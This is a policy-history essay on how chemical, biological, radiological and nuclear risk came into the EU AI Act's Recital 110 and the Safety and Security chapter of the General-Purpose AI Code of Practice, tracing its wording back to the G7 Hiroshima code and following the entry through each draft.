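# How chemical and biological risk entered the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

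## The EU rules for general-purpose AI and how the Code was written

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary rulebook for organisations that develop large AI models and offer them in the European Union. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025 to help those organisations comply with the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, cover every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into other firms' products. The third, the Safety and Security chapter, covers only providers of the most advanced models.

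A provider that signs the Safety and Security chapter agrees to look for many kinds of risk, and it must always assess four of them. CSET (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, lists these as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The four are in the chapter's Appendix 1.4, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes, while Appendix 1.1 sets out much broader types of risk, such as risks to public health, public security and fundamental rights. CBRN comes first on the list but has no higher legal rank than the other three. Its inclusion needs explaining because the Act's binding articles on general-purpose models do not mention chemical or biological weapons, which appear only in Recital 110, a paragraph of the Act's explanatory preamble.

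### Two levels of duty

*Article 53*, a European Commission web page with the Act's text as of 27 July 2026, lists four duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation of the model, give information to firms that want to build the model into their own systems, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models with public weights are exempt from the first two duties, unless the models present systemic risk. Article 53 does not require providers to find out whether their models could help someone make a weapon.

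That obligation comes from Article 55, which applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and intrusion.

"Systemic risk" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, reproduces the Article 3(65) definition in *Article 55*, its annotated copy of that article. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain,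 through the products and services that other firms build on the model.

A biological attack plainly threatens public health and public security, but it is harder to show that the risk is "specific" to the strongest models. Instructions that anyone can find in a library or get from a weak model do not meet that requirement. The case for listing CBRN therefore has to be based on uplift, the extra help an advanced model gives someone beyond what they could do without it.

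The Act first sorts models by the computing power used to train them. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can contest the presumption by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it presents no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains. A lower figure of 10^23 FLOP, which CSET gives as the point where a model counts as general-purpose, comes from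 the Commission's guidelines, not the Act.

A count of calculations does not measure anything specific to chemistry or biology. It was meant as a temporary proxy for general ability. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for the threshold to be adjusted over time and supplemented with benchmarks of capability. The chairs and vice-chairs of the Safety and Security chapter, the independent experts who wrote it, doubted that the proxy would last. In a July 2025 statement, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, they wrote that they had assumed while drafting that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties. They gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models they had in mind. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years, and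 urged the Commission to update the threshold or add criteria other than computing power. A year later, the threshold in the consolidated text of the Act was still 10^25 FLOP.

So the drafters wrote the CBRN entry for a handful of large laboratories. It may or may not suit a smaller company just above the threshold, or a specialised model well below it.

### What the Code does and does not do in law

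The Act's articles don't list the systemic risks and leave naming them largely to the Code. Under Article 56, the AI Office and the AI Board are to see that a code covers the "type and nature" of systemic risks at EU level, their sources where appropriate, and the measures for assessing and managing them. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and the AI Board represents the 27 member states. The measures have to be proportionate, considering the severity and probability of each risk, and the AI Office has to take international approaches into account. The drafters used this legal mandate to write the list of risks in Appendix 1.4 of the Code.

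Under Article 53(4) of the Act, providers may "rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standardisation bodies write at the Commission's request, and none yet existed for general-purpose models when the Code appeared. A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means that regulators will assume it complies with the Act. A signatory to the Code gets no such presumption, and the Commission can still find in an individual case that it has fallen short. Article 55 has the same arrangement for models with systemic risk, and a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". Accounts of the Code often overstate what signing it achieves. CSET, for example, wrote in July 2025 that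 adherence brings a "presumption of conformity".

Signing the Code still has practical benefits. The Commission has announced that it will trust signatories more and focus its checks on whether they keep their commitments, while providers that do not sign can expect more requests for information. Providers may also sign individual chapters. The American company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

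A signatory has to assess CBRN risk because the Code lists it. A provider that does not sign still has to assess systemic risks, because Article 55 applies to every provider of a model with systemic risk, though it has no binding list of which risks to assess. It could in principle argue that its model poses no systemic CBRN risk, but it would have to persuade the Commission, which would have the Code as a benchmark.

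The Code's formal standing has also changed since 2025. Under the 2024 version of Article 56, which the Future of Life Institute also reproduces, the AI Office and the Board assessed whether a code was adequate. The Commission could then give the code "general validity within the Union" through an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation. CSET expected that step to follow. The AI Office and the Board published their favourable assessments on 1 August 2025. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026 that amends the Act, then removed the general-validity clause and gave the assessment to the Commission, which must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The Act still refers to an "approved" code, but the adequacy assessment is now the only approval step in Article 56. The Commission may still write common rules itself if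 the drafters cannot finish a code or the AI Office finds it inadequate. During the drafting, this gave providers a reason to keep taking part, since the Commission's rules could have been more burdensome than rules they had helped to shape.

### Two ways a model can raise the danger

An AI model can worsen chemical or biological risk in two different ways, and much of the later argument over the Code's wording depends on the difference between them.

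The first is that more people become able to attempt an attack, even if the harm from any single attack does not rise. Making a toxic agent or growing a pathogen takes knowledge that most people lack. Much of it is practical, such as which step usually fails, what a bad result looks like and how to fix it. A model that correctly answers as many of these questions as a newcomer asks could stand in for some of the training or colleagues the newcomer lacks.

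The second is that an attack becomes more harmful. The user may already be a trained scientist or a well-funded group, but the model helps them find something they would not have found alone, or not as fast, such as a more dangerous agent or a more effective way to release it. The maximum harm is especially high for biology because a contagious agent keeps spreading after its release, whereas the harm from a chemical agent is roughly proportional to the quantity used.

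A simple formula distinguishes the two effects. Suppose n people could carry out an attack in a given year, each does so successfully with probability p, and an attack causes harm h. The expected harm is then n × p × h. A model that lowers the barriers raises n, and probably p as well, since attempts fail less often. A model that helps experts raises h. Multiplying either n or h by ten has the same effect on expected harm, although a government might fear the increase in h far more. The formula is crude, because people with laboratory training and people with violent intentions are mostly different people, and p will differ between groups. But it matches the Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Under the Safety and Security chapter, signatories are to interpret its risk lists in light of that definition when they are in doubt.

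A human uplift study can test whether a model lowers barriers for novices. Researchers give one group of novices the model and another group only ordinary resources, then compare how far each gets with a harmless stand-in task. The results reveal little about the other form of risk, that a specialist could use the model to make something more dangerous. Evaluators need specialists to assess that risk, and the specialists cannot check the model's answer by building what it describes. The chapter's recitals invoke the precautionary principle for risks where scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment, and this risk is a natural candidate.

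Both forms have counterparts in other fields. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a document on the website of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers the same four risks as the Code and likewise describes cyber offence in terms of lower barriers for malicious actors or greater impact. Its CBRN entry covers "attacks or accidents", so it also includes harm without malice, such as a release that a well-meaning laboratory could cause by following bad advice from a model.

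The same abilities help medicine. A model that can explain why a virus culture failed is useful to a vaccine developer for the same reason it is useful to an attacker. The drafters acknowledged this in a recital on innovation. Their example of good practice is reducing biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and they conceded that this precision takes more technical effort than blunter methods.

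### How the drafting ran

On 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force, the AI Office opened a public consultation and invited organisations and experts to take part in drafting the Code. The consultation drew nearly 430 submissions by one count, and more than 430 according to the European Commission's March 2025 web page, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Nearly 1,000 participants attended an online kick-off meeting on 30 September.

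| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | AI Office opens the consultation and the call for participants |
| 30 September 2024 | Kick-off plenary |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| 2 May 2025 | Deadline for the Code under Article 56 |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for new general-purpose models |
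| 2 August 2026 | Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

The participants worked in four groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with systemic risk. Of those three, the first covered identifying and assessing risk, the second reducing it by technical means, and the third governing it inside companies. The group on identification and assessment mainly handled the question of which risks to name. Each group had chairs and vice-chairs, unpaid independent experts selected by the AI Office, who drafted the Code.

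The AI Office invited model providers to separate workshops with the chairs, the first on 23 October 2024, three weeks before anyone outside saw a draft. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) says the first draft was based on the consultation and that workshop. The arrangement has some basis in the Act, since under Article 56 providers may "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others may "support the process". It also let companies talk to the drafters when everyone else had only sent in written answers to a questionnaire.

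The pace was hard on everyone involved. Participants had two weeks, until 28 November, to comment on the first draft. They sent 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The chairs produced a new draft three weeks after that deadline. Between the two drafts, they held working-group meetings, where participants could speak, ask questions and answer polls, and presented their work to the member states and members of the European Parliament. The Commission promised minutes of the provider workshops to all plenary participants. It had expected the third draft in mid-February, but the draft came on 11 March 2025, and the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gave participants until 30 March to respond.

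After the third draft, the chairs published nothing until the final text four months later, more than two months past the legal deadline. This was the longest gap between published versions. Written and oral exchanges continued, but there was no fourth draft to compare with the final wording, so it is hard for outsiders to trace any change that first appears in the July text.

The duties still took effect on schedule, and new models have had to comply since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to demand information, require access to a model or order a recall a year later, on 2 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) sets out.

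No one voted on the Code, and the chairs did not need consensus, so they could adopt rules that many participants disliked. They were still constrained, because the AI Office gave them legal advice throughout, the AI Office and the Board had to find the Code adequate, and it would have been of little use if no provider signed it. A given phrase may therefore come from a chair's own judgement, a company's objection in a workshop, a civil-society submission or a Commission lawyer. The chairs cannot easily say which, because each signed a declaration not to disclose details of the drafting before 10 July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval.

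## How chemical and biological weapons got into the AI Act, 2021 to 2024

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 with no rules for general-purpose models and no duty on developers to check whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The chemical and biological wording most probably entered the text between the end of November 2023 and late January 2024. No public document shows who inserted it, but much of it matches a text that the G7 governments had published shortly before, including a missing comma.

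### What the three institutions first proposed

The 2021 proposal treated an AI system like a product with an intended purpose. It banned a few practices, set strict requirements for systems with listed high-risk purposes, such as hiring or border control, and left most others alone. Chatbots faced only minimum transparency duties, as eucrim's *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act* notes. The proposal barely covered companies that trained models for others to build on. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) quotes a recital under which suppliers of "pre-trained models and data" should cooperate, as appropriate, with the firms that used them. Kutterer adds that the Commission mostly had narrow models in mind, such as those that classify images or text.

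The proposal dealt with weapons mainly by excluding AI for exclusively military purposes. None of the purposes it listed as high-risk concerned making a weapon. A person who used a chatbot to plan a poisoning would have broken criminal law, but the proposal would not have required the company that provided the chatbot to foresee that use.

The member states negotiated their position in the Council of the EU over three presidencies. Slovenia's draft of late 2021 explicitly excluded general-purpose AI. France put it back in during the first half of 2022, and the Council adopted its position under the Czech presidency on 6 December 2022. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, attributes the rules on general-purpose models to the spread of generative AI, especially after the launch of ChatGPT. That is true of the final rules, but France had raised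 the subject months before the launch, and the Council agreed its text less than a week after it.

The Council's version extended some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and left the details to a later implementing act. Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, objected that the EU's administration should not decide a question with such consequences for companies. Kutterer points out that a provider could also avoid the requirements by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of use. Even without this loophole, the requirements would not have covered chemical and biological misuse, because they depended on the list of high-risk purposes, which did not include weapons-making.

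The European Parliament went further on 14 June 2023, proposing duties for developers of "foundation models", which Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* describes as models with broad training data, general output and many possible uses. Developers would have had to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. A biological attack fits under health and safety, but Parliament's article on these models did not name weapons. The duties covered the model itself, whatever product someone later made from it. Without that step, the Act would have had no provision under which to address a risk like CBRN, which arises when an ordinary user asks a general-purpose model for dangerous information.

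### The fight over regulating the models at all

Representatives of the Commission, Council and Parliament negotiate EU laws in closed meetings called trilogues. They held four on the AI Act between June and October 2023 and agreed some of the less controversial parts first. The rules for general-purpose models were still unsettled in November, when France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding ones. They wanted the law to regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying models to self-regulation. Under their proposal, developers would publish model cards, which are short technical descriptions of a model and its limits, and would at first face no sanctions. Clifford Chance's *The EU's AI Act* (2023), a law firm briefing on the deal, describes the alternative to binding rules as "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", together with European standards.

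Two young European companies stood to gain, and both lobbied against duties on the models themselves. Mistral, founded in Paris in April 2023, had Cédric O, a former French digital minister, as an adviser and shareholder. Aleph Alpha, from Heidelberg, was Germany's best-known developer of language models. The public record does not show how much they influenced the joint paper, but the governments' motive is fairly clear. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* reports that France and Germany were still arguing for looser rules on the most powerful systems in the weeks before the ambassadors' vote, to protect their "national champions".

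The companies also argued that a general-purpose model has no fixed purpose, so its developer cannot list everything that could go wrong with it, whereas the firm that turns it into a medical adviser or a recruitment tool knows its users and the setting. Product-safety law, on which the Act was built, normally works from intended use. The companies' competitive argument was that fixed compliance costs are a heavier burden for a start-up than for Google or OpenAI.

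The Future of Life Institute had pressed since 2021 for the Act to cover general-purpose AI. In April 2023, researchers associated with the AI Now Institute in New York, who were more concerned with bias and the power of large companies, warned against letting developers escape responsibility with a disclaimer. That September, The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, proposed duties that grew with a model's capabilities. All three argued that only the developer can examine the training data, test a model before release and change how it behaves. If the developer does not do this, hundreds of smaller firms inherit the same defect, and most of them cannot find or fix it.

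Chemical and biological misuse was about the best example the advocates of regulation had in that disagreement. Somebody who asks a general chatbot how to grow a pathogen is not using a high-risk application, and often no firm other than the developer is involved, so if the developer does not test for this, no one else is required to. But the example does not appear to have been central to their campaign. The advocates asked for duties on the models as a whole, and do not seem to have demanded a separate clause on chemical or biological weapons. The known objections were just as general. Bitkom complained about implementing acts, and the three governments about rules for models and the loss of competitiveness. Two days after the deal was struck, Hacker (2023), in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, named the definition of AI, the foundation-model rules and the treatment of open source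 among its weak points.

So the dispute was about whether there would be a duty to manage systemic risk, and hardly at all about which risks it would cover. One likely reason France, Germany and Italy said nothing about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks is that, as G7 members, they had endorsed wording on those risks in a voluntary code on 30 October 2023. They would have found it awkward to reject the same wording a few weeks later.

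The compromise set two levels of binding duty, which the European Commission (2023) presented as a "binding but balanced framework". It also kept the codes that the three governments had wanted instead of binding duties, but as a way of meeting those duties. This is very probably why a code of practice was given the task of naming the systemic risks.

Lobbying continued after the deal. Agence Europe's *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions* reports that France was still trying to change parts of the text in late January 2024. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, announced his government's support on 30 January, and all 27 ambassadors approved the text on 2 February. They also gave the Commission several extra tasks, and Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024) reports that Germany and France had asked for action on practical questions. In late February, about two weeks before Parliament's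 final vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of Parliament complained that the argument about European independence had misled them.

### What the texts of November and December 2023 added

The text changed quickly in the last ten days of negotiations. The starting point was a note that the Spanish presidency sent to the member states' ambassadors on 28 November, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The note merged the Council's and Parliament's approaches into a set of articles on general-purpose models, with extra duties for models with systemic risk.

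The note defined systemic risk as the potential for serious harm to the economy and society, "including risks to national security, public policy and public health". It did not mention weapons. The adopted definition replaced "national security" with "public security", possibly because national security remains the responsibility of the member states and is excluded from the Act's scope. The change has little effect on CBRN risks, since a chemical attack on civilians is a public-security matter.

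The November draft presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 operations. Parliament wanted a lower figure, and the negotiators settled on 10^25, according to the presidency's summary of 26 January 2024 in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The duty to assess dangerous capabilities therefore begins at a tenth of the computing power the Council had asked for.

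The phrase "international approaches", which appears in Article 56 of the adopted Act, was already in the November note, though in a different place. Under the note, providers of models with systemic risk were to engage with the Commission on codes of practice "taking into account international approaches".

The note had no recital on chemical or biological risk, but this is weak evidence about when Recital 110's weapons clause was written, because the note contained few recitals of any kind. Those attached to the section on general-purpose models dealt with the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms), with a placeholder for more. The final trilogue ran from 6 to 8 December, and in January 2024 the negotiators did further technical work to align the recitals with the agreed articles. An unofficial final text was circulating by 22 January, according to Sidley's *Unofficial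 Final Text of EU AI Act Released* (2024). If the weapons clause did not exist before the November note, officials wrote it in the eight weeks between the two documents, in meetings that left no public minutes.

### Where Recital 110 got its words

Recital 110 contains two lists. One gives broad kinds of harm, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health and safety. The other includes the CBRN clause and lists risks that, according to the European Commission's *Recital 110*, "international approaches have so far identified the need to pay attention to". The legislators did not name these approaches or present the list as their own finding.

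Two documents from 2023 contain close versions of the clause. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out voluntary promises that leading American AI companies made to the Biden administration in July. The companies agreed to test models more powerful than any then on the market and to pay particular attention to five groups of risks. On 30 October, the G7 published its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which is also voluntary and has a longer list of risks under its first recommended action.

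| Part of the clause | White House, July 2023 | G7, October 2023 | Recital 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | "Bio, chemical, and radiological risks" | "Chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear risks" | "chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear risks" |
| Mechanism | "systems can lower barriers to entry" | "advanced AI systems can lower barriers to entry" | "barriers to entry can be lowered" |
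| Who or what is included | no such phrase | "including for non-state actors" | "including for weapons development" |
| Stages | "development, design, acquisition, or use" | "development, design acquisition, or use" | "development, design acquisition, or use" |

Wherever the American and G7 texts differ on agents or stages, the recital follows the G7 text. For example, the White House text omits nuclear risk, while the G7 code and the recital include it. A missing comma is stronger evidence that the recital's wording came from the G7 code. The American companies promised to consider the "design" and the "acquisition" of weapons, two separate steps. The G7 code omits the comma between them, leaving "design acquisition", which has no obvious meaning. The error appears in the copy on the Japanese foreign ministry's website and in a differently typeset copy on an Italian banking-law site, so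 it is not a slip by one web editor. The Act repeats the error, which two drafters are unlikely to have made independently in the same place.

The word "including" also suggests that the recital was adapted from the G7 code. In the G7 code, it introduces non-state actors, such as terrorist groups. The recital doesn't mention non-state actors, but it still has "including", now before weapons development. It reads as if somebody cut a phrase from the G7 sentence. Read literally, the cut widened the clause, because weapons development became one example of what lower barriers might allow, and the text no longer singles out any type of attacker.

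The rest of the recital's list supports the comparison, following the order of the G7 list almost exactly. Like the G7 code, it mentions interference with critical infrastructure and models "training other models", neither of which is in the White House text. It ends with the G7's warning of a chain reaction that could affect "an entire domain activity", another phrase that is unlikely to appear in both texts by chance.

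The first item in the recital's list, "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", comes from the Bletchley Declaration, since the G7 code does not contain those words. The EU and 28 countries signed the declaration at the AI summit in Britain on 1 November 2023, and it named biotechnology as an area of special concern. Having two sources would explain why the recital uses the plural "approaches".

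No negotiator or document confirms that anyone copied the clause from the G7 code, but the inference is strong. The EU took part in the Hiroshima process, and the Commission published the code on the day it came out (European Commission, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems*, 2023). Kutterer writes that the Commission guided the provisional agreement on general-purpose models. Commission officials therefore had the text and an opportunity to use it, though Council or Parliament officials could also have taken the clause from the published code.

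The evidence is stronger for the earlier step, from Washington to the G7. The White House announced in July that it would work with allies on an international code of conduct. Inflection, one of the companies that made the American commitments, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code built on those commitments. If both steps are right, the EU's first legal text on AI and biological weapons goes back to an agreement between the US government and a few American companies.

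In all three versions, the CBRN clause mentions lower barriers to entry but not the risk that a model could help a trained scientist make something worse than would otherwise exist. The words "such as" in each version leave room for that risk, and the recital's separate reference to chain reactions may relate to it.

The evidence behind the concern was thin in July 2023. In its comment on the American commitments, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cited two results (CNAS, 2023). Researchers had reversed a drug-discovery tool to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, both known and new. Others had shown that a system based on GPT-4 could plan and carry out chemistry experiments, some of which involved synthesising chemical weapons. These are reasons to test models, but neither measured how much AI helps novices. The drug-discovery tool was also a specialised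 model, while Recital 110 is about general-purpose models.

### "Biological sequences" in Annex XIII

The Act refers to biology in one other place, Annex XIII, which lists the criteria the Commission must consider when deciding whether to designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk. One criterion covers a model's modalities, meaning the kinds of data it takes in and produces, such as text or images, and includes "the specific type of inputs and outputs (e.g. biological sequences)". A biological sequence is the order of the building blocks in DNA, RNA or a protein, written as a string of letters.

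The November note had a shorter annex for the same purpose. Its criteria were the number of parameters or the quality or size of the dataset, the cost of training, and performance benchmarks. The Spanish presidency's next proposal, which Kutterer analysed from a leaked copy, had added modality by 7 December. The presidency's summary of January 2024 also mentions "input and output modalities". Neither account quotes the biological example, so its exact date is uncertain, but it was probably added with the modality criterion or soon afterwards.

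An American source is also possible. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the day the G7 code came out, as VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct* noted at the time. The order required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on "biological sequence data", the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, because a model trained on genetic or protein data might be dangerous at a far smaller size than a chatbot. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

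The Act's negotiators seem to have known about this scheme. The order appeared five weeks before the modality criterion did, and the Council's November draft used the same general threshold as the order, 10^26. Annex XIII also refers to different thresholds for different modalities, the principle behind the order's separate figure for biology.

The case is still much weaker than the one for the G7 code. "Biological sequence" is the ordinary scientific term, so both texts could have used it independently, and they share no mistake that would suggest copying. The Council's November draft had the 10^26 figure but nothing about biology, so if it drew on the order, it initially left that part out. Annex XIII does not copy the order's mechanism either, because it sets no number for biological data and leaves the matter to the Commission's judgement. Recital 110 also does not follow the order's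 language on CBRN, which referred to making it easier for "non-experts" to "synthesize" weapons. The texts show at most that the order may have prompted the example.

The annex applies only to models that already count as general-purpose, which limits its use for models that work solely with proteins or genomes.

### Why it matters that the clause is in a recital

The articles and annexes of an EU regulation are legally binding. The recitals in its preamble explain why the legislators adopted them. In *Nilsson* (1998), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a preamble has no binding legal force and that nobody can rely on it to depart from the actual provisions. Courts do use recitals to interpret ambiguous provisions.

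A provider therefore cannot break Recital 110. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it has to show that they infringed the Act's binding provisions or failed to comply with the Commission's demands. The Commission can, however, use the recital to settle an argument about what the Act means. The Act defines systemic risk by reference to "public health" and "public security" without giving examples. If a provider claimed that those words did not cover help with a biological weapon, the Commission could cite Recital 110 in reply. The recital would not help if the Commission's case were weak on other parts of the definition, such as the requirement that the risk be specific to the strongest models.

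Annex XIII is binding, unlike Recital 110, but it covers much less. It requires the Commission to consider whether a model handles biological sequences. It places no obligations on the provider and does not mention weapons or misuse.

Recital 110 also does not rank the risks it lists. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) drew on the Act's examples, including those in Recital 110, to search the academic literature, and sorted the risks in 86 papers into 13 categories. It put chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons under "warfare"; other categories included discrimination, the environment and harm to animals. Readers who started from the recital could arrive at a much longer list than the Code's four risks, with CBRN in no special position.

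The recital has one link to a binding rule, Article 56, which requires the AI Office to take into account the same "international approaches" that the recital's CBRN clause rests on. When drafting of the Code began in the autumn of 2024, anyone who wanted CBRN on the list could therefore cite an article of the Act as well as its preamble.

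## The CBRN entry in the three drafts and the final Code

CBRN risk was on the mandatory list in all four published versions of the Code. The list shrank from six risks in November 2024 to four in March 2025, while the CBRN entry became broader. At first the entry covered only attacks with weapons. The final version also covers accidents, and it includes both ways a model can raise the danger, by letting more people attempt an attack and by making an attack more harmful.

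| Version | CBRN entry | Other risks on the mandatory list | Optional risks and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Second of six. Weapons attacks only, with no mention of lower barriers or greater impact | Cyber offence; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Signatories "may identify" others, such as major accidents, large-scale surveillance or harm to infrastructure |
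| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Second of five. Weapons attacks, with lower barriers for malicious actors as the example | Cyber offence; harmful manipulation; large-scale discrimination; loss of human oversight | Signatories must consider others, such as major accidents, privacy infringements and illegal content |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Second of four. Accidents and greater impact joined the entry in this draft or in the final text | Cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, major accidents, critical infrastructure |
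| Final Code, 10 July 2025 | First of four. "Attacks or accidents", through lower barriers or greater impact | Loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Examples under five broad types of risk, including major accidents and discrimination |

### How the entry grew

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) lists CBRN in Measure 6, a taxonomy of systemic risks on which signatories would base their assessments. The one-sentence entry describes "dual-use science risks", or risks from knowledge with both peaceful and hostile applications. It covers, among other things, attacks made possible by "weapons development, design, acquisition, and use". The G7 code and Recital 110 list the same four stages in the same order, but omit one of the commas.

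The law firm Freshfields said at the time that the draft's types of risk seemed to be inspired by international sources such as the G7 code. The chairs partly confirmed this in December, when they published their selection criteria and named the G7 code among the frameworks they had used. They also named the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI of May 2024, which had "Dual use science risks" as a heading. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, had led that report.

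The November entry left out the G7's phrase about lower barriers to entry, so "enabling" could mean helping either a novice or an expert. The entry did not cover a laboratory accident that resulted from a model's bad advice. Accidents appeared only in a separate sentence, among the further risks that signatories could choose to identify.

In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the entry still covered only weapons attacks, but the chairs brought back the G7's mechanism as an example, "significantly lowering the barriers of entry for malicious actors". In the formula n × p × h, this example concerns the number of people who could carry out an attack (n) and their chance of success (p), not the harm each attack does (h). Because it was only an example, a provider could not safely conclude that help to experts was out of scope. But a provider that based its testing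 plan on the example would have tested help to novices.

The chairs also added a note that the entry was "without prejudice to legitimate scientific research" and to beneficial applications. The final entry has no such note, but the recital on innovation contains a similar caution about biomedical capabilities.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template for companies that draws mainly on the third draft, shows why the choice between novices and experts matters. Its suggested threshold for unacceptable risk is met when a model's expert-level guidance makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a chemical or biological weapon capable of killing more than 100 people. An optional second threshold covers a model that could raise experts to the level of a leading state weapons programme. If a company adopted only the first, its tests might miss a model that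 helps novices little but specialists a great deal. METR made clear that the Code does not prescribe these thresholds, so the absence of accidents from METR's scenarios does not show that the March entry left them out.

The final entry, in Appendix 1.4 of the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), is wider than the December one in four respects:

- It covers "attacks or accidents", so harm without malice now counts.
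- It includes significantly increasing the potential impact of an attack, as an alternative to significantly lowering the barriers.
- It adds release and distribution to the stages at which a model might help.
- It refers to "weapons or materials", which takes in a pathogen or toxic chemical that nobody has yet made into a weapon.

The second of these makes the largest difference to what a provider has to look for. Under the December wording, a provider could at least have argued that a model useful only to trained virologists did not lower any barrier, since virologists already have the expertise. The final wording rules out that argument because it joins the two effects with "or", so either is enough. The word "significantly" still leaves room for dispute over how much help a model must give.

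The chairs do not appear to have publicly explained any of these four additions, or why CBRN moved from second place to first. The drafters may have gone back to the order in the G7 code and Recital 110, which both put CBRN before cyber offence. Short summaries of the Code tend to miss the wider scope. For example, the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes the final entry as the development of CBRN weapons, which leaves out accidents, materials and the use of existing weapons.

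### What left the list

Two risks lost their separate place on the mandatory list. One was automated AI research, the use of models to develop further models, which the chairs feared could speed up AI development unpredictably. In December they moved it under loss of human oversight, as one example of how people might lose control, and also added it to the list of dangerous capabilities. The final chapter keeps it in both places, but a provider no longer has to treat it as a systemic risk in its own right.

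The chairs did not mention the merger in their note on the December changes, but they wrote that they had clarified that "model capabilities are not risks in themselves". The merger is consistent with that principle, since automating research is a capability and any harm would come later. The principle may have been the reason for the merger, but this is an inference.

The other risk removed was large-scale discrimination, and its removal caused far more argument. The entry had covered only illegal discrimination from the start, and in December the chairs narrowed it further by tying it to a model's own tendencies and excluding intentional misuse. In March they moved it from the mandatory list to a separate appendix. A joint letter from civil-society groups, published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights organisation (CDT, 2025), gives the appendix's title as "Other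 types of risks for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks". The December draft would have committed signatories to considering the risks outside the main list, but the March draft made that consideration only "potential".

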